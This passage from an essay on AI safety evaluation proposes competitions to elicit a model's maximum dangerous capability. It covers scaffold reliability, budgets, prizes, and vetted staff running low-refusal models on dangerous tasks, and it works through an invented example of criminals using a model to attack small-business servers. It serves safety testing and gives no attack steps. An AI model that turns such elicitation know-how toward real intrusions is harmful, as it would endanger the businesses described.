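M measures lasting differences between models. A measures how much a model's relative performance depends on the task, B how much it depends on the scaffold, and C the remaining variation. Adding tasks shrinks A/T and the last term, but not B/S. If M and B are equal and the test uses two scaffolds, reliability cannot exceed 1/(1 + 1/2), or about 0.67, even with unlimited tasks. Ten scaffolds would raise that limit to about 0.91.

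Most of the nine benchmarks studied in the greatest detail had results from only two scaffolds, and the others from three. The benchmarks ranked complete agents very reliably (0.935 to 0.994), but ranked the models inside them much less reliably (0.148 to 0.841). Unlimited extra tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks, it would have risen only from 0.148 to 0.153.

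With so few scaffolds, the researchers could only roughly estimate the scaffold's effect. Their results also concern rankings, while a danger threshold depends on the score itself, which they found less reliable. Still, their advice to spend money on more scaffolds applies even more strongly to a search for the maximum, since each new scaffold is another chance to find a better method. Running fewer tasks can free up some of the money. When the aim was to compare models across many kinds of work, about 14 tasks from each of the nine benchmarks gave a reliability of about 0.71 for $8,144, while the full set cost more than $47,000.

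### Budgets, access and prizes

Limits on computing should match what the relevant attacker could afford. A limit that is too low makes the model look safer than it is, while a very high one makes the contest expensive and may exceed any real attacker's budget. Organisers rarely know an attacker's budget exactly, so they should also run the leading agents with several times the limit and report how much the scores rise.

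Using a model that rarely refuses keeps refusals from lowering the scores, but giving hundreds of unvetted entrants access to it could cause the harm that the contest is meant to assess. A safer contest would have two stages. Entrants would first build their scaffolds with the public model on harmless tasks that need similar skills. Vetted staff would then run the best scaffolds on the dangerous tasks, using the low-refusal model in a secure environment, and entrants would never see the output. This would lower performance somewhat, because entrants couldn't adapt their scaffolds to the second model or to the dangerous tasks.

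Palisade's elicitation bounties were cheap because entrants had reasons to take part besides the prize money. A specialist without such reasons would compare the expected prize with ordinary pay. A 10% chance of winning $50,000 is worth $5,000, which pays for about 33 hours at $150 an hour. Larger prizes help, but guaranteed payments to invited specialists would more dependably secure several hundred hours of work.

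According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*, the 2026 contest set aside $75,000 in smaller prizes for the best entries at two deadlines partway through, provided that the winners published their code. Sharing code improves entries overall, but it leads teams to copy one another, which makes a plateau in their scores less informative. Organisers who want independent attempts should delay the publication of code until the contest ends.

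A result applies only to the model that the teams used, so organisers need new rounds as models change. Metaculus holds a main tournament every four months, which is still slow for a company that wants to release a model within weeks. Organisers could run the full contest on an existing model and then try its best scaffolds on each new one. This is quick and cheap, but a scaffold that suits one model can limit the performance of the next, as CORE-Agent did with Opus 4.5.

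### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to know whether criminals could use one of its models to break into small businesses' servers. It considers the model dangerous if they could succeed on 75% of a defined kind of task. It assumes the criminals can't get the model's weights and would spend up to $25 per task on using the model. All the numbers here are invented.

The organisers write 400 tasks. They give 100 to entrants for practice and randomly divide the rest into a leaderboard set of 100 and a final set of 200. Forty teams enter, including ten specialist teams that the organisers pay. Vetted staff run the agents with a low-refusal model.

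| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 400 tasks at $1,000 each | $400,000 |
| Payments to ten specialist teams | $200,000 |
| Prizes | $200,000 |
| $5,000 of model use per team for practice | $200,000 |
| Three leaderboard runs per team | $300,000 |
| One final run per team | $200,000 |
| Final tasks repeated by the top five teams at $100 per task | $100,000 |
| Staff, security and log review | $400,000 |
| **Total** | **$2,000,000** |

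Each team submits an agent to the leaderboard at the end of every month. The organisers stop after the third month if the average score of the five best teams has risen by less than 3 points since the second month. Otherwise they extend the competition one month at a time, up to six months in total. Each extra month costs about $100,000 in leaderboard runs. If scores are still rising after six months, the organisers report the result only as a lower bound on what the models can do.

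They use an average because luck affects single scores too much. If 13% of outcomes change when an agent runs again, as they did on Liu and Han's hardest software repairs, one team's score on 100 tasks will typically move by 3.6 points between runs, and the average of five teams' scores by about 1.6. Even with the average, luck would hide a real rise of 4 points about a quarter of the time.

Suppose the contest stops after three months. On the leaderboard set, the best agent scores 60% and the reference agent 32%. On the final set, the best agent passes 104 of 200 tasks, but reviewers reject four of the solutions as invalid, which lowers its score to 50%. The reference agent scores 28%. The winner's lead has shrunk from 28 points to 22, so its leaderboard score may have been inflated by 6 points, though chance could easily produce such a difference with sets this small. This estimate matters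 for the stopping rule, which relies on leaderboard scores, but doesn't affect the final score.

For a cautious lower bound, the organisers subtract about 11 points from the 50% to get 39%, because the winner among 40 teams was probably lucky. For the upper bound, they first add 6 points in case the agent that was really the best had bad luck.

The organisers must also allow for what more effort could have achieved. Suppose the best score was 2 points higher with all 40 teams than in random groups of 20, the third month added 2 points, and the $100 budget added 3. Before the contest, the organisers had promised to double the total of these gains, so the margin is 14 points. The upper bound is therefore 50 + 6 + 14 = 70%. The 6 points come from a standard 95% calculation, but the doubling is a judgement. A plateau makes the doubling reasonable but can't prove that the margin is large enough.

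The result would justify this sentence:

> As of the contest's closing date, we estimate that criminals without the model's weights could get this version of the model to complete between 39% and 70% of tasks of this kind. This assumes they spend up to $25 per task and use methods like those our 40 teams tried.

This would support treating the model as below the company's 75% threshold, but not as below a threshold of 65%. It provides no evidence about a government with its own attack tools, a later version of the model or a new kind of scaffold.

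### The same money for one expert team

An in-house team would also need tasks and computing, which might use $500,000 of the $2 million. At $250,000 per person a year, the rest would pay six specialists for a year, or about 12,000 hours of work. If the 40 teams in the contest spent 150 hours each, they would work half as much, 6,000 hours in total.

The in-house team could work with the low-refusal model from the start, study its failures on dangerous tasks and train it further. The team could also begin before the model's release without showing it to outsiders. If the company has only a basic scaffold, the money is probably better spent first on hiring such a team, since most of the gains in earlier contests came from a second competent attempt.

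But six colleagues may all miss the same thing, and a company that wants to release its model has little reason to pay them to keep looking. Palisade's own agent kept up with the outside entries in one contest but not in the next, and Metaculus's simple bots eventually fell behind the crowd. The organisers discovered both gaps only because outsiders had entered.

A company that can afford both a competition and in-house testing should enter its own agent in the competition under the same rules as everyone else. If an outside team beats that agent by 15 points on the final tasks, the company's own test underestimated the model by roughly that much, apart from luck. If no team beats it, the company has better grounds for a small safety margin than its own staff could have provided.
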